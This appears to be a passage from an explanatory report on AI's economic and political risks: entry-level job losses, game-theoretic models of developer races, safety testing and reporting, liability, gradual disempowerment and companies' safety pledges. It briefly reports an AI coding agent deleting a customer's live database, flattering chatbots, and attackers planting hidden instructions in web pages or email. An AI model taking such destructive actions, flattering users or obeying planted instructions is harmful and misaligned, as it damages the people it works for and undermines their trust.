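The evidence of harm is stronger for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examines payroll records for millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, which makes a general slowdown in hiring a less likely explanation.

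A loss of this size would barely show in national totals. Suppose two million young people work in the most exposed occupations and 13 per cent of their jobs disappear. That would be 260,000 jobs, or less than 0.2 per cent of employment in the United States. The national figures can rule out mass displacement so far, but they can't show whether a particular group is losing jobs.

Other research has found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records, and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The Danish records end in 2024 and the American ones in mid-2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, found that 13 conclude that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement. It criticises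 some of the most cited studies for relying only on AI companies' data about how people use their products. Such data can show that people use AI for a task, but not whether employers have hired fewer people as a result.

Fewer entry-level jobs could cause further harm later, because people learn senior work by doing junior work first. Gaur (2026) modelled this in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, using career histories from LinkedIn profiles. A financial analyst, for example, may pick up the skills to become a financial manager, a job that AI is less able to do. In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. One plausible reason is that firms with fewer trained candidates for senior posts have more to gain from automating those posts. A firm that stops hiring analysts has little reason to consider the lost training,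 since many of the analysts it trained would have left to become managers elsewhere.

Young people can respond to automation by starting in different occupations, and Gaur finds that this reduces automation's effect on relative wages and spreads the gains more evenly between people with different skills. But this adjustment takes time, and it helps people who have not yet chosen a career more than those who have just trained for one that firms are automating.

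## Whether competition makes AI developers take more risk

Advanced AI developers compete with one another, so a developer that tests a new model for three months instead of three weeks may lose customers to a rival. But releasing a dangerous model could harm people who never chose to use it. Economists who have modelled this choice mostly agree that having a rival makes a developer less careful. They disagree about what happens as more rivals join and about whether developers could hold back voluntarily.

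### An early model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

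A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, while losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team chooses:

s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. As n grows, the expected loss from cutting safety shrinks while the gain stays the same, so teams take less care.

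With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities, not even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team's capability** | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others.

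Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that states have less reason to cut corners when they learn they are far apart in a race, and more reason when they learn they are close.

In this model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. With five uninformed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on the model to study a promise by developers to share very large profits, which would leave the losers of the race better off.

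### Why firms might race towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

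They also find that a firm can expect to gain from winning the race to AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the winner should expect a loss. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and haste has raised the risk of catastrophe to 60 per cent. The winner then has an expected loss of 20, but a firm that loses the race has an expected loss of 60, so each firm still prefers to win.

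| Outcome | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|
| **Nobody builds AGI** | 0 |
| **The company builds it first** | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| **A rival builds it first** | −60 |

The company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it loses 40 more if a rival wins than if it wins itself. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

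*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region". A shared catastrophe harms a company equally whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect the difference between winning and losing. If the loss from a catastrophe in the example were 200 instead of 100, winning would be worth −80 and losing −120, and the difference would still be 40. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter the company. This reasoning holds only if a rival would build AGI anyway and would be just as dangerous, and a company well ahead of everyone else can't assume either.

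### Mergers, resource limits and careful rivals

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, mergers would lower the share of resources that goes to speed by reducing the number of firms. Mergers would also leave customers with fewer sellers, which tends to raise prices.

Limits on computing power are harder to judge. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. A likely reason is that firms with more resources have a shorter wait. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, so they hurry to build it. A shorter wait gives them less reason to hurry and leaves more resources for safety. Above the critical number, firms expect AGI to bring a loss, so they have a reason to delay it, and a shorter wait weakens that reason. A limit on computing power could therefore make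 AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

A firm that convincingly commits to caution can also make its rivals more careful, and so can a government project that puts safety first. In the example, this could happen if the rival's AGI carried a risk of only 10 per cent. Losing would then be worth −10 to the company and winning −20, so the company would do best to slow down and let the careful rival win, or to become equally careful itself.

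Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of them. This could help explain why several AI chief executives called for a shared slowdown in September 2026.

### How the number of rivals matters

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race between AI labs during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calibrates the model so that three racing labs reproduce a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

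| Labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Two racing** | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three racing** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five racing** | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three, if speed did not help to win the prize** | 55 months | 12% |
| **Three under a common rule that delays them by at most a year** | 30 months | 47% |
| **Three under a common rule with no such limit** | 69 months | 6% |

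These figures depend on the borrowed scenario, so they are not forecasts, but they show how two problems reinforce each other. A lab ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. If each lab counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 per cent. Labs also respond to extra safety by speeding up, so when Gan makes every lab spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

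Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one firm's restraint will lead its rivals to slow down. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors than the AGI race paper he co-wrote a year later. In the earlier model, risk is highest with two competitors, provided that each would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. Each competitor chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and the least restricted technology alone determines the risk. With ten competitors, loosening restrictions slightly has less effect on who wins than with two, so each has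 less to gain from recklessness.

The main difference is how an extra developer affects risk. If each one is a new source of danger or takes resources away from safety, as in the two 2026 models, more developers mean more risk. If only the most reckless developer matters, a third or fourth rival may add no further risk. A second developer may still add risk in either case, since Polborn also finds that a developer with no rivals would choose more safety.

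### Whether developers could hold back on their own

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. Each firm can speed up or pause at any time and can see what the other is doing.

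If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable. A firm that gets too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up, and firms that are level with each other pause together. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, so firms will race if they expect each other to, but can sustain restraint if they expect that instead.

This contradicts the result that a worse catastrophe deters nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, whereas in the "suicide region" a rival would create the same danger anyway. A clear leader therefore seems more likely to hold back than one of several evenly matched companies.

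Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, knowing more about rivals usually increased the risk, but teams chose their level of safety once and could not react to what others did. Information about a rival is more useful to firms that can change course, since each can promise to stay slow only as long as the other does.

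Developers have hidden leads. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to compare the models available to most of Anthropic's employees with the company's public models. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research.

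### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simple race in pairs. Each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. After at least five rounds, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

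Suppose a race with the 90 per cent maximum lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safety get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins and can expect about 99 points, because the risk of a setback is only 10 per cent. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect about 7 points.

The 136 people with the 90 per cent maximum made unsafe choices 56.4 per cent of the time, and the 105 with the 60 per cent maximum did so 55.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with the higher maximum. People's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. In the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, 64.0 per cent of choices were unsafe.

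They then looked for other patterns, of which the clearest was imitation. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safety in the previous round, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this effect was not statistically significant when they excluded players' first choices. Among people who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another unsafe choice.

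Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking. Setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk. Real developers can harm other people, which gives them less reason to be careful, but they also have reputations, lawyers and regulators to consider.

### Testing time and late safety reports

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, instead of the months they once had. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, so a shorter testing period need not be less careful, but these tests mainly look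 for problems that someone has already thought of.

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with an important model. In 2025 three of the leading companies released models without one:

| Model | Release | Report | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 25 March | 16 April | The release was experimental and Google had tested it |
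| **OpenAI's GPT-4.1** | 14 April | No separate report | The model was not at the frontier |
| **xAI's Grok 4** | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

When a company reports its test results late, customers are already using the model before outsiders can check what the tests found. The company could therefore gain the benefits of an early release without outsiders knowing whether it had been careful, though a late report does not show that it skipped its tests.

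Some departing staff have blamed competition. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that even if one lab wanted to be responsible, others could "cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously". People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but they have seen internal decisions that outsiders can't see.

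More recent complaints concern models that companies use internally. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written research with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, say developers have often not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, *Fortune*). Industry insiders also told Mills that the race may be incompatible with safety.

None of this isolates the effect of competition, because a company with no rivals might also publish late, out of carelessness or to keep secrets. The clearest evidence that developers react to one another comes from decisions about products. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on some tests, Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to improve ChatGPT. This shows how quickly a developer responds to a rival, but not that it gave up safety to do so, since much of the work he postponed was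 commercial, including advertising.

### When safety helps a company to compete

A company can also win business by being safer, because customers want products that work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised that the model was harder to trick with hidden instructions than any other leading model. An attacker might plant such instructions in a web page or an email. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to care about this.

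Customers can also punish a failure quickly. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The customer complained publicly, and within days Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones. Competition helps in a case like this because the harm is sudden, it falls on the buyer, and the buyer knows which product caused it.

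Rivalry can make companies release a product too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms whose technologies may share the same hidden fault. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, but it also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe. If a fault is fairly unlikely, both firms may release too early. If it is more likely, each may wait for the other to release first, even when both would earn more by releasing together. The more alike their technologies are, the greater the danger that they race to release too early. This is a concern in an industry where companies use similar methods.

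Courts can make a company take harm to other people into account by holding it liable. Choi and colleagues find that, for a firm with no rivals, liability gives the right incentive to release or wait when the ratio of the harm the firm does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. If the firm pays $1 of every $5 of harm, its incentive is right when customers gain $4 for each $1 of profit. If they gain less, the firm releases too readily. Even the right amount of liability would not remove the advantage of beating a rival to market.

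Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. For example, after families sued Character.AI, it decided to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. But a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion.

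Insurers can reward care by charging careful companies less, but only if they can estimate the risk and survive a bad year. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. An insurer can pay for one client's large loss, but might not survive if a fault in a widely used model caused thousands of losses at once.

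These pressures are therefore strongest against data leaks, deleted files and other failures that customers notice. They do much less to prevent lost jobs, weakened institutions or a pricing agent that quietly keeps prices high, because the people harmed often aren't the buyers and may never learn the cause. They can also encourage a harmful feature when buyers like it, as many users liked flattery.

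Customers have the least influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, because they never see it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum period of testing before any internal use, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period would start when the developer registers each new version of a model with an auditor. Developers would then gain less from rushing, as with aircraft certification.

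## Whether people keep influence once the economy needs less of their work

Job losses and weak demand can make people poorer, but voters in a democracy can insist on compensation. The harm becomes a catastrophe only if people also lose the power to correct it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose that power without any AI system rebelling or any sudden leap in AI ability. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence.

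### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying to, by being useful to them. A government that wants tax revenue, for example, has a reason to run good schools even if nobody campaigns for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this indirect influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

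American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and can afford it because the customer's own work is useful to someone else. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer earn the wages that give companies a reason to serve them. Companies would also have reason to let AI choose investments and suppliers, as in the production web. Some people might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers rely on AI sooner.

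Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose people's spending directs 90 per cent of an economy and AI systems direct the rest. If the human part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI part by 10 per cent, after 50 years people are more than four times as rich but direct only a quarter of the economy. If the price of land has risen as fast as the whole economy, about 16-fold, they can afford less than a third as much land as before.

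Culture has also depended on people, but in a different way: ideas and customs spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to material themselves, which could help ideas spread even if they are bad for people. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies imitate it. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

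Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their governments needed educated citizens. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to apply a cruel rule. If AI supplied the revenue, surveillance, weapons and administration, a government could govern without their consent. Elections might continue even as politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

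### How losses spread and why they might last

If the economy no longer needed people's work, relying on the state for protection could weaken their political influence. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes, so they have little to bargain with if it later bans protests. A government that controlled what AI systems could publish, to protect people from manipulation, would likewise gain power over what voters believe. Lobbying by AI companies could meanwhile speed up automation.

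*Polarization by Design* (2025) models how cheaper persuasion could affect politics. Under majority rule, an elite may benefit from keeping the public divided, and AI lets it do so faster. But if rival elites take turns in power, each has some reason to unite the public, because its rivals could easily win over a divided one. Cheap persuasion is therefore more dangerous where one group already faces little opposition.

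Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because it would remove the usual ways of regaining that influence. Past tyrannies needed people to run them and could collapse if they failed to meet their population's basic needs. An AI-run security service might stop a revolt before it began, and a country that restored human control might fall behind its rivals.

People might also lose the necessary skills. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models workers who stay adaptable by experimenting, which takes resources. In the model, automation can reduce how much they experiment. Below a critical level, the economy settles into rigid routines and stays there even if people stop using the AI. Deliberate efforts to rebuild skills might still help.

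Permanent disempowerment is harder to show than dependence on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect recovery to be difficult, but do not show that it would be impossible. They believe people can still prevent the outcome.

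### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes. Governments that depend on taxes invest in schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A rentier state has little of this incentive, and Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that rely on AI to have equally little reason to invest in people. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the government would gain nothing economically by paying for them.

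Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, so its producers have a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries. They also cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on how military technology has changed who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with the best weapons. Iron later let rulers arm large numbers of ordinary people, and economic inequality fell. Cheap autonomous weapons could make ordinary people less important to armies again.

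### What oil wealth does to governments

The evidence supports part of the comparison. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviewed dozens of studies, most of which found that oil helps autocracies survive. No autocracy with a high oil income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross found much less support for the idea that oil turns democracies into autocracies, and no consensus about how oil affects politics.

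Governments tend to become more democratic when their countries' oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a 100-point democracy scale had risen by about 9 points relative to the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. This fits the theory that rulers with less oil money find it harder to buy support. It also suggests that oil's political effects are partly reversible, though income from AI might never decline in the same way.

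Countries that were already democratic seem to have some protection. Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 countries that found oil with similar countries that did not in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. Democracy usually suffered in the long run, but not in countries that were highly democratic beforehand. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging because many of the countries that will earn the most from AI are already democracies. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and still needs its workers, so it has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine describe.

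Material welfare is a separate matter from influence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the oil comparison to argue for taxing AI early, but wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, yet its infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog find in *From Rents to Welfare* that oil-rich rulers are more generous when they fear rebellion, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s.

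In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) found that major resource discoveries raised average income and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions. This resembles relative disempowerment, in which people live better but have less influence.

Oil revenue often goes straight to the state, whereas AI profits go to companies that the state must tax. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, which is calibrated to the European Union, finds that automation shrinks the tax base and that deficits grow unless public services take up a smaller share of the economy. Governments might therefore have good reason to protect jobs for some years, because they would still need the taxes that workers pay.

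### A worst case modelled on colonialism

In the essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) writes that AI could, but is unlikely to, leave most people destitute and perhaps even lead to their extermination. Carvalho considers the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent. A milder one is that of Japan's samurai, who lost their place in society once conscripts with rifles could defeat expert swordsmen.

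Carvalho describes three processes that could produce this outcome:

- **Concentration of power.** Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and can punish a country by cutting off its access to AI.
- **Broken institutions.** Elites no longer need workers or soldiers, so they have a reason to dismantle public education and none to support a basic income.
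- **Falling human productivity.** People put less effort into learning skills that AI already has, and find fewer successful people to learn from. Total output might shrink, leaving no boom to share.

Colonised peoples also suffered conquest, disease and the seizure of their land, so we can't infer from their history what would happen to people who lost only their economic role. Kulveit and colleagues use a similar comparison to make the more modest claim that Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

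Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool and wants political institutions to adapt too. If many companies supplied advanced AI, none could easily threaten a whole country. But Carvalho acknowledges that the other two processes do not depend on how well AI companies are protected from competition. More competition would not make employers need people again, and in most models of the AI race it makes developers less careful.

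### Votes, property and pensions

The most direct objection to the worry about disempowerment is that people would still have the legal power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this objection in *How to Count AIs*, which proposes companies that AI systems run but identifiable people own.

Retired people show that a group can keep its influence without working. According to an article in The Political Quarterly, British governments protected pensions during two decades of disappointing economic performance, partly because of older voters. Nearly 70 per cent of these voters backed the governing Conservatives in 2019. Another article in the same journal calls the evidence that Britain is run for the old "rather mixed", but describes pensioners' relative prosperity as a political achievement and adds that welfare states have purposes besides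 economic efficiency.

But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes, have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Their example shows that voters can protect a group that doesn't work, though not that they could still do so if hardly anyone worked.

Property has a similar weakness, because it protects only the people who own it, and even large owners can lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

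All these objections rely on a state that protects votes, pensions and property, and AI could change that state's incentives. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), elites share just enough wealth to prevent a revolution. Because the danger of revolution passes, people can't trust a ruler's promises unless institutions, such as the right to vote, also bind later rulers. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments tended to extend the vote when revolution seemed more likely. In the 1880s, Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

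This history partly supports both sides. People won the vote partly because rulers feared them, so rulers with AI-run armies might feel free to take it away. But people wanted the vote because it would outlast rulers' fear, and it often has. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. The argument is therefore most convincing for autocracies and weak democracies. In a strong democracy, someone would have to dismantle the courts, elections and free press while many people still had the power to resist.

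### Resistance and AI on the citizens' side

Many people would probably resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects conflict and political movements, possibly long before AI can replace most people, because people respond to what they think is coming. The industrial revolution caused so much unrest that governments built welfare states to prevent something worse.

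Jedlička shows that people's influence is unlikely to decline smoothly, but does not show that resistance would succeed. Resistance has the best chance while employers and armies still need people, since a strike does little harm to a company with no human staff. A slow transition would therefore help only if people recognised the danger early enough.

AI could also make citizens more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Someone who can't afford a lawyer might use AI to challenge a decision to stop their benefits. But the agency could use AI too, so the result would depend on which side gained more. Drago and Laine support such tools but expect AI to replace workers before the tools are ready.

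### What researchers have measured so far

The central claim is still untested, because no modern economy or government has stopped needing human workers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that, even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It also warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

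The most direct measurements concern individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for patterns in real conversations with AI that could undermine a person's agency or judgement. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says it believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial, but it found that potentially disempowering conversations were becoming more common. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly once they seemed to have acted on them. Flattering chatbots pose a similar problem, because people like them too.

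These findings do not measure gradual disempowerment itself, because a person who takes bad advice from a chatbot has not thereby lost the vote or a job. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that the two are connected through work. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. If so, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces any workers.

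Figures on how widely people use AI are a poor measure of how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who lets AI write all their code may have gained power rather than lost it, and recommends interviewing users as well. Official titles can also mislead. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, lists as a warning sign that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use online public services, and its new title alone does not show that officials have given up any decisions.

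In Stiefenhofer's economic model, from *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, whether people remain economically useful depends on how quickly the cost of expanding AI rises. If costs rise more slowly than the amount of AI, AI can grow without limit until wages and employment collapse. If they rise faster, perhaps because energy and chips become scarce, AI stops growing while people are still economically useful.

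Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A large rise in that share, mainly from AI companies, would be a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But it could also be a false alarm, because Norway has remained a democracy while getting a much larger share of its revenue from oil.

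## Companies' promises to hold back and their agreements to slow down

Since 2018, several AI developers have promised in writing to hold back if their technology became too dangerous. Each company wrote its own promise and could change it, and several added exceptions that depended on what rivals did. In September 2026, leaders of four top developers said publicly that the industry should slow down together. This raised a legal problem, because US law restricts agreements between competitors.

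### Promises that a company makes alone

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, and that it would work out the details case by case.

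OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and to help it instead, could make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers take less risk when losing matters less to them, and it matters less to a company that can expect to share in the winner's success. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and a company that believes it is the most careful developer will seldom decide that a rival qualifies. It would also have to tell its investors that it was giving up the market they had paid it to win.

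Later safety policies are more specific about dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also make allowances for careless rivals.

| Policy | What the company said it would do | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Have safeguards in place before it releases a model with dangerous abilities | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
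| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Tighten security and other protections as models reach critical abilities | Its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| **Anthropic, before February 2026** | Pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
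| **Anthropic, from February 2026** | Publish safety goals and regular risk reports | It will delay development if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

OpenAI's exception required the company to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

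The reasoning behind these exceptions is that a safeguard does little good if people can get around it by going to a competitor. Suppose 100 people want help with a dangerous task. OpenAI's safeguards stop them all, but 90 get the same help elsewhere. The safeguards then keep only 10 people from getting help, and they may still annoy legitimate customers. But if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain, perhaps only 30 people switch. Dropping the safeguards would then raise the number who get help from 30 to 100.

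Such exceptions can also reinforce one another. If every company is allowed to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, a single reckless developer can lower the standard across the industry.

Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. In February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead.

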